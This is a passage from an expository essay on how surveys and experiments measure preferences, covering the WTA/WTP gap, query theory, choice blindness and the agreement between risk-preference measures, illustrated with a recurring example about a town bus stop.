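Kahneman and colleagues are not persuaded by either example. The payment for safer water quadrupled, but the risk rose about 600-fold. If each tenfold increase in risk raised the payment by the same proportion, that proportion was about 65%. This is a much stronger response than the one to the number of birds, but still far from proportional. In the harbour study, the two birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, and the fish were the white croaker and the kelp bass. People may have cared more about eagles than croakers, in which case the result has little to do with the number of species.

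Payments don't have to be proportional to be rational, however. Someone might care a great deal about saving the first 2,000 birds and much less about the rest. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a test that allows for this. Apart from a small correction for the money already spent, it requires that:

payment for the whole = payment for one part + payment for the rest, once the first part is secure

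By this test, a person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 should pay about $8 to save the other 198,000 after someone has saved the first 2,000. We can't tell from the three averages whether people would offer that little. Kahneman and colleagues consider it implausible that people would stop caring so early, and add that polluters would benefit if the public were content with a few clean lakes.

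Other evidence conflicts with the test more directly. In a 1993 study, people were willing to pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone. Others first named a sum for environmental protection as a whole and then divided it up, and they allocated 29 cents to the same oil spill protection.

Better surveys can make people notice quantity, but people don't necessarily combine it with their other concerns as economic theory requires. Kahneman and Ritov varied the appeal of a species and the share of its population that had disappeared. People gave more when the loss was larger, but the increase was about the same for popular and unpopular species. Suppose someone would give $5 to make up a small loss of dolphins and $1 for a similar loss of an obscure fish. If the loss is five times as large and each animal counts as much as before, the payments should be $25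 and $5. If the person instead adds a flat $4 for a large loss, the payments will be $9 and $5. The dolphins then appear to matter less than twice as much as the fish, instead of five times as much.

Insensitivity to quantity therefore mainly distorts the ratios between payments. Their order is often still right because people usually offer at least a little more for a larger good, although the middle group in the bird survey offered slightly less than the first. Suppose the town asks what residents would pay to spare some households from bus noise. If residents offer about £20 whether the route passes 10 homes or 100, each home on the short route will seem to matter ten times as much as each home on the long one. Using another currency or converting the payments to a scale from 0 to 100 would not correct this error.

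### Equal outrage, unequal dollars

Answers given in money can also be erratic even when people agree about the seriousness of what they are judging. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) studied punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. In the experiment, 899 people eligible for jury service each read ten of 28 imaginary cases in which a company's product had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was on a seven-point scale, some rated how severely to punish it on another, and the rest named a sum in dollars.

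If people agree, most of the variation in their answers should come from differences between the cases. These are the shares that did, with the dollar awards also converted to logarithms:

| Answer | Share of variation due to the cases |
|---|---|
| Outrage rating | 29% |
| Punishment rating | 49% |
| Award in dollars | 6% |
| Logarithm of the award | 42% |

The experimenters also simulated juries by grouping people's answers on a computer. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports that groups made up only of men, women, rich people or poor people would rank the cases similarly. Exxon, which had an interest in how juries set punitive damages, paid for the study but did not take responsibility for its conclusions.

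The large improvement from taking logarithms is a clue to what goes wrong with dollars. A seven-point scale has a top, so a juror who thinks a case is about as bad as such cases get knows roughly what number to give. Dollars start at zero but have no upper limit, and nobody tells the juror what a typical case is worth. Like listeners who rate tones without a reference tone, each juror has to settle on a private unit:

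award = private unit × outrage

Suppose that two jurors feel exactly the same outrage at three cases. One thinks in units of $100,000 and the other in units of $1 million:

| Case | Outrage of both jurors | First juror's award | Second juror's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Serious | 4 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Worst | 6 | $600,000 | $6 million |

The second juror awards ten times as much as the first in every case, although they agree about every company. Both award three times as much in the worst case as in the mild one. Taking logarithms turns the tenfold ratio into a constant difference and reduces the influence of a few enormous awards. Using only the rank order of each juror's awards removes the difference between the jurors. Ranking increased the share of variation due to the cases to 51% for dollars, compared with 42% for outrage, so the dollar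 answers were no worse than the ratings as a guide to the order of the cases.

Real awards vary about as much as those in the example. Sunstein (2024) writes in *The outrage heuristic* that groups that rate a defendant's conduct at four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that the features of a case predicted the logarithm of the actual jury award fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this, but reply that the dollar amount is what matters to plaintiffs and defendants, not its logarithm.

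An open-ended scale therefore affects only the units of a single person's answers. The order stays the same, and so do the ratios if the person keeps the same unit throughout. Across people, even the order can be wrong. If the first juror decides the worst case and the second decides the mild one, the company that behaved better pays more than three times as much. Deliberation doesn't solve this problem. In a later experiment with about 3,000 people, Sunstein and others found that juries usually awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand. In 27% of cases, the award was at least as high as the highest sum that any member had first proposed.

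Private units also weaken Kahneman and colleagues' inference that comparing cases changes the outrage people feel. They asked 114 people to set punitive damages for a child's serious injury, for a business fraud, or for both. People who saw one case typically awarded $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Those who saw both typically awarded $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. Kahneman and colleagues argue that "big" can mean one size for a bird and another for a car, but a metre is the same length for both, and they treat dollars like metres. Yet if jurors have no fixed unit for converting outrage into dollars, they may use one unit for fraud when they see it alone and another when they see it beside an injured child, so the change in awards doesn't prove that their outrage changed.

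It is also unclear how much of the difference between people's units is arbitrary. Kahneman and colleagues found no significant link between the size of people's awards and their demographic characteristics or the importance they attached to features of a case, but say they lack the data to separate the arbitrary part from the meaningful one. Dollar awards also reflect some information about a case that the ratings do not. People demanded more from large companies than from small ones, although company size did not affect their ratings of outrage or punishment. This is reasonable, since a fine that would ruin a small firm might be trivial to a large one.

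Martin asks for £500 to live with the bus stop and Ines asks for £50. The whole gap could equally come from private units, a real difference in how much they mind, or a difference in what a pound is worth to them, but anchors could not explain it. Their ratings of 60 and 90 don't depend on what a pound is worth to them, but they may still reflect private units. Ines may give 100 to the worst thing a council could do to her street, while Martin may give it to losing his house. Mock jurors who give the same rating may also differ in how outraged they feel, because the top of a scale doesn't represent a fixed amount of feeling.

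Kahneman and colleagues suggest providing a common reference. Experts and the public would first agree on dollar values for a few imaginary cases of environmental damage, and people would then say where a real case fell among them. The town could similarly tell every resident to count a weekly bin lorry at 7 a.m. as 10 and rate the bus stop relative to that. If Ines then gave 30 and Martin 20, both would be counting in bin lorries, so their numbers would share a unit in one sense. But her objection would be 1.5 times as strong as his only if the lorry bothers them equally, and the survey can't establish that.

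### The spacing of a list

Instead of asking an open-ended question, researchers can offer a list of sums and record which ones a person accepts, but they then have to decide which sums to list. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, tested how this decision affects people's apparent attitudes to risk. They asked 240 people in Britain to choose between sure sums and gambles on winning £400, or between sure losses and gambles on losing £400.

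One list contained £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400, whatever the chance of winning. A 1% chance of £400 is worth £4 on average, so five of the seven sums are above the average value. A 99% chance is worth £396 on average, so only the £400 is above it. The other list used evenly spaced sums centred on the average value, which ran from £0.40 to £7.60 for the 1% chance.

With the unevenly spaced list, people seemed cautious about gains about 31% of the time when the chance of a gain was small and 82% of the time when it was large. They seemed cautious about losses 68% of the time when the chance of a loss was small and 19% of the time when it was large. This is the same fourfold pattern that Shubatt and Yang could produce or reverse by changing the units of the answer. With evenly spaced lists, people seemed cautious 87% of the time about gains and 21% of the time about losses,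 and the chance of winning or losing made no significant difference.

Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their attitudes to risk while answering. Part of the change may instead come from how they calculated each person's value for a gamble, which was the midpoint between the highest sum the person refused and the lowest sum they accepted. Suppose someone values the 1% chance at £3.50, which is cautious because the gamble is worth £4 on average. On the uneven list, this person refuses £2.70 and accepts £7.30, so the midpoint is £5 and they are counted as a risk-taker. On the even list, with the same preference, they refuse £2.80 and accept £4, and the midpoint of £3.40 correctly identifies them as cautious. This can't be the whole explanation, because at a 10% chance the calculation can have the opposite effect. The neighbouring sums on the uneven list are then £20 and £54.20,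 with a midpoint of £37.10, so someone who values the gamble at £45, above its average value of £40, is counted as cautious.

Whatever the cause, the spacing can change whether a person appears to prefer a gamble or its average value, and it can also change the ratio between two people's answers. Suppose the town offers monthly payments of £10, £20, £40, £400 and £600, and takes midpoints in the same way. Ines, who would accept £50, refuses £40 and takes £400, so the town records £220. Martin, who would accept £500, refuses £400 and takes £600, so it records £500. Martin's minimum is ten times Ines's, but his recorded figure is only a little more than twice hers. Without the £400 option, the town would record £320 for both.

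## How an answer is put together from memory and defended afterwards

Even with a well-spaced list of sums, the town would have to decide whether to ask residents what they would accept to live with the bus stop or what they would pay to keep it away. According to standard economic theory, the two figures should be close for something that is small compared with a person's income, but in experiments they usually aren't. When experimenters give coffee mugs to only some people, the owners ask for much more to part with a mug than the others offer for one. This difference is known as the endowment effect.

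### How large the gap is

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 201 comparisons of selling and buying prices from 45 studies, for goods that included chocolates, hunting licences, nuclear waste sites and contaminated sandwiches. The ratio of the average selling price to the average buying price had a mean of 7.17 and a median of 2.60. A few very large ratios pulled the mean above the median, even though Horowitz and McConnell left out the largest, 2,858, which came from a study of salmonella.

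The gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) is widest for health, safety and public goods, narrower for ordinary goods and lotteries, and narrowest for money paid at different dates. It disappears for tokens that simply stand for money. Using real rather than hypothetical payments made no significant difference to the gap. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found an overall WTA/WTP ratio of 3.28, and confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary goods and that weak experimental methods can't fully explain it. But Horowitz and McConnell's review found larger gaps with procedures that reward honest prices, while Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones.

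The gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) also depends on other details of the method. *Effects of study design characteristics on the WTA–WTP disparity*, a 2005 meta-analysis, found smaller gaps when the same people both bought and sold and when researchers reached a price through a series of bids. It found larger gaps when people had to pay out of pocket than when they paid indirectly, for example by giving up a tax reduction. In health care, *Valuing healthcare goods and services* (2020) reports smaller ratios of WTA to WTP than the earlier reviews, but the size depends on how researchers calculate the ratio and how they treat answers of zero.

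The choice between the two questions also implies a view about rights. Asking Ines what she would accept treats the quiet street as hers to give up, and asking what she would pay treats it as something she has to buy. At the median ratio, someone who would accept £50 would pay only about £19. If the town asked Ines one question and Martin the other, it would favour the one asked what they would accept.

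### Losses, mistakes and caution

Economists most often explain the gap by loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose that having a mug is worth $4 to someone, that an extra dollar is always worth the same, and that losses count λ times as much as gains. A seller loses a mug and gains money, while a buyer gains a mug and loses money, so:

selling price = λ × $4

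buying price = $4 / λ

If λ is 1.5, the person sells for $6 but pays only $2.67. The ratio of the two prices is λ², or 2.25, and a λ of about 1.6 would produce the median ratio in Horowitz and McConnell's review. On this account, the value of the mug is fixed, and researchers who knew λ could calculate it from either price.

The account also implies that people who are more averse to losses when they gamble should show a larger gap between buying and selling prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), using four surveys covering 4,000 American adults, who both bought and sold lottery tickets for real money. One measure of loss aversion used a gamble with equal chances of a fixed gain and a loss, and recorded how large the loss had to be for a person to consider the gamble no better than nothing. The usual gap appeared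 in every group they examined, but its size was unrelated to any of their three measures of loss aversion, even after they corrected for measurement error.

Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva found the relation among students, and Simon Gächter and colleagues found it with a physical object and a non-student sample in Germany. A later survey of a representative German sample did not find it. Chapman and colleagues saw hints of a link among people who scored in the top 5–10% on a measure of IQ, which might explain the results with students. Loss aversion may therefore contribute for some people, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause in the general population.

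Chapman and colleagues also found that the correlation between people's selling prices and their buying prices was zero or slightly negative, depending on the analysis. Two small studies in Horowitz and McConnell's review had found correlations of 0.35 and 0.24. Loss aversion could produce a correlation near zero, because differences in how much people like a ticket move both prices in the same direction, while differences in λ move them in opposite directions. But then measured loss aversion should have predicted the gap. Whatever the cause, the town couldn't convert residents' selling prices into buying prices by dividing them all by 2.60, because the people who ask the most to give something up may not be the ones who would pay the most for it.

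Chapman and colleagues consider caution as one alternative explanation. If Ines thinks peace and quiet is worth between £40 and £120 a month, she may refuse to give it up for less than £120 and refuse to pay more than £40 for it. Her selling price would then be three times her buying price, even if she had no special dislike of losses. A cautious person states the low end of the range when buying and the high end when selling, whereas a person in Shubatt and Yang's model states the middle.

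Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap arises because participants misunderstand the experiment. When they gave participants extensive training and paid practice with the random-offer procedure, the gap in prices for mugs disappeared. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler tried the same approach in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (2015), but the gap remained, even among people who had never chosen an option plainly worse than another in the practice rounds. FORRT's replication record for the 2005 study lists only this one attempt, so the disagreement rests on very few experiments. Still, understanding the rules is evidently not always enough to remove the gap.

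The wording of a task can also change prices even when there is nothing to misunderstand. In an experiment in *“Selling” Value*, people stated the lowest price for which they would part with a set of pens. The median answer was $6 when the question used the word "sell" and $5 when it used "take". The two groups liked the pens equally, and their estimates of the shop price did not differ significantly. The word "sell" may have led people to think first about what they could get for the pens, or about why the pens were worth keeping.

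### The order of thought

Query theory explains the gap by the order in which people think of reasons. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). A person who has to put a price on a mug probably has no price in memory, but does have memories of mugs and of things to spend money on. On their account, the person turns these into a price in several steps:

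1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, called queries, such as "Why would I want to keep this mug?" and "Why would I rather have the money?"
2. They answer these queries one at a time.
3. Recalling reasons on one side makes reasons on the other side harder to recall, so the first query produces more reasons than the second. Memory researchers call this output interference, and it also happens when people try to recall the words on a list.
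4. The task determines which query comes first. An owner begins with reasons to keep the mug, and someone without one begins with reasons to take the money.
5. The price depends on the balance of the reasons recalled.

Suppose Ines could think of three bad things about a bus stop outside her flat (engines, voices and litter) and three good things (a shorter walk, a safer trip home and easier visits from her sister). Suppose also that her first query to memory brings back all three reasons on one side, and her second brings back only one on the other. If the town asks what she would accept to live with the stop, she will start with the objections and have three of them and one benefit in mind. If it asks what she would pay to have the stop, she may start with the benefits and have three benefits and one objection in mind. Her memory holds the same six reasons in both cases, and she would give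 each of them sincerely.

Johnson and colleagues compared people who already owned a mug with people who could choose between receiving a mug and receiving cash. This was a fairer comparison than buying and selling, because both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, and neither had to spend their own money. Participants listed their thoughts as they decided. Owners listed more reasons to value the mug and listed them earlier, and these reasons predicted the prices they gave.

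People could still have settled on a price first and thought of the reasons afterwards. Johnson and colleagues therefore told some participants which kind of reason to list first. When owners began with the advantages of the money and non-owners began with the advantages of the mug, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own a mug, so ownership may matter largely because it affects what people think of first.

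Later experiments support the theory but suggest that changing the order of the queries reduces framing effects without eliminating them. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 27 papers on several kinds of framing effect, in which different descriptions of the same options lead to different decisions. These effects averaged 0.92 standard deviations without any intervention and 0.39 when experimenters manipulated the order of the queries. If answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who saw one description would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person who saw the other about 74% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

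The link between descriptions and thoughts is weaker. Changing the description shifted the order of people's thoughts by 0.34 standard deviations on average. The order and content of their thoughts accounted for only part of the description's effect on their decisions. Johnson and Elke Weber, who both helped develop query theory, co-wrote this meta-analysis with two others, so an independent review would be useful.

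It is also unclear what the intervention changes. Telling an owner to start with the advantages of money may interfere with recall, as it should under query theory, but it may also hint that money deserves more attention. Query theory is mainly about memory, so it makes no direct prediction when all the relevant facts are listed on a form, as in the experiments with gambles, where participants could see the chances and prizes throughout. Extending the theory to those cases requires the further claim that people look at the facts on the page in a biased order, which is close to saying that the task shifts the weights they give to money and chance.

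Loss aversion and query theory could both be right. In *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson traced how people looked up information while choosing. Their data suggested that people immediately registered a loss as bad, and that this first reaction biased their later comparisons. If so, reversing the order of people's thoughts would reduce the gap without removing it, which fits the pooled results.

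### A value as a rank among remembered examples

Query theory starts from remembered reasons. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown built a theory from remembered amounts instead, in *Decision by Sampling* (2006). They suppose that people can't look up the value of £50 on an internal scale. All they can do is bring a few other sums to mind and judge whether £50 is more or less than each. The value of an amount is then its rank:

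value = number of remembered amounts that are smaller / number of remembered amounts

Suppose the town offers Ines £50 a month, and she has just looked through her small bills. The sums that come to mind are £6, £9, £15, £22, £35 and £80. The £50 is more than five of the six, so its value is 0.83, and the offer seems generous. If she has been thinking about the cost of housing instead, she may recall £35, £80, £95, £140, £400 and £900. The £50 is then more than only one of the six, so its value is 0.17.

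If Ines accepts any payment that exceeds at least four of the sums she remembers, the least she will accept is just over £22 in the first case and just over £140 in the second. An increase from £50 to £100 also counts for twice as much in the second case, because it passes two remembered sums instead of one. She knows all of these amounts on both occasions and compares them correctly.

Stewart and colleagues used payments into and out of British bank accounts as a rough guide to the amounts people have in memory. Small payments out were more common than small payments in, so a loss of £50 outranks a larger share of remembered losses than a gain of £50 does of remembered gains. The theory therefore predicts that the loss will seem bigger than the gain, much as it would if people were averse to losses, without assuming any special feeling about losses.

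This explanation is neat, but the experimental evidence for it is less secure. In 2015 Stewart and two colleagues reported that they could change how people seemed to value money by changing the range of sums in an experiment. Alempaki and colleagues, including Stewart, re-examined the result in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (2019). They found the effect again when they repeated the experiments, but it also appeared in versions where the theory predicted none, and it disappeared when they compared people's choices directly instead of fitting a formula to them, so the formula may have produced it. That doesn't refute decision by sampling, but it removes what had looked like some of the best support for it.

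The two theories suggest different precautions. If the problem is the order in which residents think of reasons, the town could ask half of them to start with the benefits of the stop and half with the drawbacks. If the problem is the amounts they remember, it could give everyone the same list of everyday costs to compare with. Ines and Martin would then have the same costs in front of them, but somebody would still have to choose the list, and a different list would lead to different payments.

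Under both theories, a person's price can also change while their memories, reasons and dislike of noise stay the same, so it is hard to infer from an unstable price that nothing stable lies behind it. The same person can give £22 one day and £140 another. A researcher who knew what the person remembered, and in what order, could in principle predict both answers, but neither theory gives grounds for calling either one the person's real price.

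### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can usually give reasons for an answer, even when they may not have known what they wanted. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found evidence of this in the 1970s when they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and shoppers instead cited differences in quality that did not exist.

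In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Many people still explained why they had preferred that face, sometimes citing features that the face they had chosen did not have. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

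*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews these experiments and reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. It also reports similar blindness among people who compare AI answers. The faces were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the choice, so the low detection rate might show only that people quickly forget trivial decisions.

Moral questions are a harder test because people are likely to have views on them before an experiment begins. Hall and colleagues asked people to mark on a clipboard questionnaire how far they agreed with statements on moral issues. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of some statements but left the answers in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be free to monitor email might now appear to have agreed that it should not. According to Wu, participants noticed between 33% and 50% of the reversals when asked to explain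 their answers. In many of the remaining cases, they argued for the opposite of the position they had marked a few minutes earlier.

People noticed moral reversals much more often than swapped faces, as one would expect if more of their moral views were formed before the experiment. But the comparison is loose, since a reversed sentence and a swapped photograph differ in many other ways. Missing a reversal also doesn't prove that a person had no view, because they may have misread the sentence and trusted the pen mark.

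Some people may also notice the swap without saying so. Speaking up means accusing the experimenter of a mistake, and a participant who is unsure may prefer to play along. Wu cites recent pupil measurements that suggest some participants who raised no objection had registered the swap. If many did, the detection rates are too low, and some participants invented reasons out of politeness. This weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose. It does less to weaken the claim that their explanations are poor evidence of a preference, because a polite participant can evidently defend either option convincingly.

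### Preferences that follow the choice

Politeness also can't easily explain what happened later. After the experimenters swapped the faces, people's later choices tended to favour the face they had been led to believe they preferred. In another study that Wu describes, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. People seem to have built their later answers partly from memories of answers they never gave.

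Psychologists have long believed that real choices have this effect too. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen option's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this could happen without any change in preference. Suppose random error leads someone to rate two holiday destinations at 6 when one is really worth 7 to them and the other 5. They will probably choose the one worth 7. When they rate the two again, the scores will on average be 7 and 5, and the choice will seem to have caused the gap.

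One control for this error is to have people rate some options twice before choosing. The ratings should still move apart by the amount Chen and Risen describe, but the choice can't have caused this because it hasn't happened yet. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* applied this control to ratings of holiday destinations. Among 24 people who were reminded of their choices, the ratings moved apart significantly more when the choice came between the two ratings than when it came after both. So choosing did change preferences, at least for people who were reminded of their choices, though the group was small.

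Swapping the photograph a person chose for the one they rejected provides a different kind of control. If a choice merely reveals an existing preference, someone who picked the first face should pick it again, even after being handed the other photograph. Some people would switch anyway because they were never sure, but an experimenter can measure how often that happens without a swap. Any extra switching towards the face they mistakenly defended must come from the swap or from defending it.

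These results complicate the common practice of checking an answer by reading it back and asking whether it is right. If the town's system recorded Ines's rating as 60 instead of 90 and asked her to explain it, she might well notice, since the stop affects her. If she didn't, she could give good reasons for a moderate objection and then give another moderate rating the next time. The system would then have two matching answers and an explanation, all resulting from its own mistake.

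## Whether different measures agree and answers settle with practice

Asking a question again by a different method is a stricter check than reading the answer back. If the town's system recorded Ines's rating wrongly, that mistake wouldn't also lower the payment she asks for. If a single quantity lies behind both answers, residents who give high ratings should also tend to ask for large payments. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. It is a weaker requirement than procedure invariance, because answers from two methods can correlate perfectly even if one method doubles everybody's answer or adds ten to it.

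### Allowing for random error

Even two good methods won't correlate perfectly, because each has random error. Suppose the variance between people's answers to a question is 100, of which 60 comes from real differences between them and 40 from error. The question's reliability is then 0.6. Researchers often estimate reliability by asking the same people twice. If the real differences stay the same and the errors are independent, the two sets of answers will correlate at 0.6.

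With two different methods, independent errors make each set of answers more spread out without making them move together, so they lower the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one method × reliability of the other)

The true correlation is the one between the underlying quantities. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the true correlation is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If the two methods measured the same quantity, the true correlation would be 1 and researchers would observe 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.3 therefore suggests that the methods measure related but distinct quantities.

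The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. The same observed correlation would imply a corrected correlation of 0.6 if the reliabilities were 0.5, and about 0.38 if they were 0.8. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, notes that a common way of calculating the uncertainty treats the reliabilities as known, and offers a more cautious method for small samples. Reliability estimated by asking people twice will be too low if their preferences really changed in between, and too high if they remembered their earlier answers.

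A high correlation also does not prove that the methods measure a preference. In Loomes and Pogrebna's study, the slider values that participants gave for two $-bets agreed closely with each other but hardly matched the participants' choices.

### Six games and 39 measures

The largest comparisons of methods concern risk preference, or how willing people are to take risks. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin six tasks with real money at stake. In one, people earned money each time they pumped up a balloon on a screen, but lost it if the balloon burst. In another, they turned over cards, adding to their winnings with each one, until they chose to stop or hit a losing card. The other four involved choices between lotteries or similar gambles.

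Everybody took fewer risks with the balloon than would maximise their average payoff, while 79% took too many with the cards. Rank correlations could still have been high if the same people were the most daring in both games, but those between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. When the researchers fitted a standard model of risky choice, losses counted 1.36 and 1.64 times as much as gains for the typical person in two of the lottery tasks, but only 0.43 times as much in the card game.

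Correcting for measurement error made little difference. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences during the task, but they also note that all the correlations were positive, so the tasks may have something in common.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, studied the same 1,507 people, so their results are not an independent test. They used 39 measures. Twenty-two came from people's descriptions of themselves, such as whether they generally take risks, nine from tasks like the balloon, and eight from reports of risky habits such as smoking and gambling. Six months later, 109 people did everything again. These are the average correlations:

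| | Within the group | With self-descriptions | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.20 | – | 0.68 |
| Reported habits | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Applying the correction to these averages raises the correlation between self-descriptions and tasks from 0.06 to only about 0.11. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose, but the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained. They did not analyze the corrected figures further, because some tasks were so unreliable that the correction inflated their correlations. They cite a recommendation to use the correction only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7.

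They also looked for a general factor, a single score for each person that captures what many measures share, as general intelligence does for tests of different abilities. They found one, and people's scores on it six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, higher than for almost any single measure. But it explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. Their full model explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about a fifth of the total. None of the 13 measures that fitted the model best was a task.

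Frey and colleagues cite evidence about impulsivity against the objection that people merely repeat a settled opinion of themselves as daring or careful, whether or not it is true. Self-reports of impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with reports from people who know the person, while tasks correlate with those reports at only about 0.1. They suggest that people answer questions about themselves by recalling many real episodes, while each task prompts its own set of thoughts. That would explain why self-descriptions are stable, but it would also make them summaries of past behaviour, which may indicate little about how much somebody wants a particular gamble today.

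### The newest pooled data

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.19). According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or above.

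Average reliability was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported habits and 0.25 for tasks. Correlations between measures of the same type averaged 0.41 for self-descriptions, 0.21 for reported habits and 0.20 for tasks, and correlations between measures of different types were about 0.1 or less. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that unreliability is the main reason for the poor agreement, because reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations.

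That figure shows that reliability hardly predicts which pairs of measures agree, but not how well they would agree without random error. Correcting the averages for this error gives about 0.8 among the tasks (0.20 / 0.25), 0.67 among the self-descriptions, and at most about 0.26 between the two. On this calculation, the tasks may have a good deal in common after all, but it isn't what the self-descriptions measure.

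The 0.8 is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for the reliability of the tasks runs from 0.17 to 0.34. That puts the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.59 to 1.18, and no correlation can exceed 1. The pooled tasks were also mostly financial, so they may have resembled one another more than the balloon and card tasks do. The separation between tasks and self-descriptions is better supported, since it appears in both datasets and remains after the correction.

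*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a report on how AI agents might learn their users' attitudes to risk, quotes a review by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. They were not surprised that different methods give different estimates of how cautious people are, but found it "troubling" that the methods also rank people differently. VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends choosing a method that resembles the decision in question, and ideally checking the result with a second one. For example, a town that wanted to know how residents feel about bus stops would ask them about bus stops instead of inferring their feelings from choices between lotteries.

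### Stable preferences with uneven errors

Many experiments on preference reversals report only group percentages, such as how many people chose the safer bet and how many priced it higher. People usually look more cautious when they choose than when they set prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's error model could not explain why most people chose one bet while most priced the other higher, but it assumed everyone makes errors at the same rate.

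O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, drop that assumption. The weakest version of their model requires only that each person favours the same bet more than half the time in both tasks. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 prefer the safer bet and 40 the riskier one, and that everyone chooses the bet they prefer 90% of the time. On average, 54 + 4 = 58 people will choose the safer bet. Now suppose that those who prefer the riskier bet also price it higher 90% of the time, but those who prefer the safer one find pricing hard and price it higher only 55% of the time. Then, on average, only 33 + 4 = 37 people will price the safer bet higher, so the majority favours the safer bet when choosing and the riskier one when pricing, even though each person's preference is the same in both tasks.

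O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious in choices than in valuations. Yet even under the strictest assumptions, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second fell significantly outside the range of results that stable preferences could produce. This is weaker evidence for stable preferences than it seems, because that range covers half of all possible results.

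The recent experiments allowed a more demanding test because they recorded choices and valuations from the same people. Assuming that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious in about half the groups and valuations in the other half, which departs from the familiar pattern. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and valuations when the lottery had three outcomes. The paper acknowledges that a rejection could mean that the bell curves are wrong and the preferences stable. But if the pattern is real, researchers can't correct valuations by making them all a little more cautious.

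### One state of health under four methods

Health economists put numbers on states of health so that they can compare treatments for different diseases. Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997), in *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, asked 104 students to value 13 states. One combined severe pain with some anxiety and some problems in walking and everyday activities, but no difficulty in washing or dressing. Four of the methods gave it these average values on a scale from 0 to 100:

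- Standard gamble: 65.2. Students compared the state with a gamble between the best and worst health they could imagine. On average, the two were equally good when the gamble had a 65.2% chance of the best health.
- Time trade-off: 59.0. Ten years in the state were as good as 5.9 years in the best imaginable health, with the worst for the remaining time.
- Visual scale: 31.1. Students marked the state on a drawing of a thermometer, with the worst imaginable health at 0 and the best at 100.
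- Willingness to pay: 60.1. Out of 700 guilders of monthly spending money, students would give up about 279 to be healthy again, which left them with about 60% of it.

The gamble and the time trade-off usually use death as the worst outcome. Krabbe and colleagues replaced it with the worst imaginable health to make the methods easier to compare.

All four methods put the 13 states in nearly the same order, but they disagreed about the gaps. Compare the state above with a severe one, in which a person has some anxiety and severe problems of every other kind, and a mild one, in which the only problem is some difficulty in washing or dressing. These are the gains from two possible treatments:

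| | From severe to painful | From painful to mild |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 30.8 | 31.0 |
| Time trade-off | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| Visual scale | 20.4 | 37.1 |
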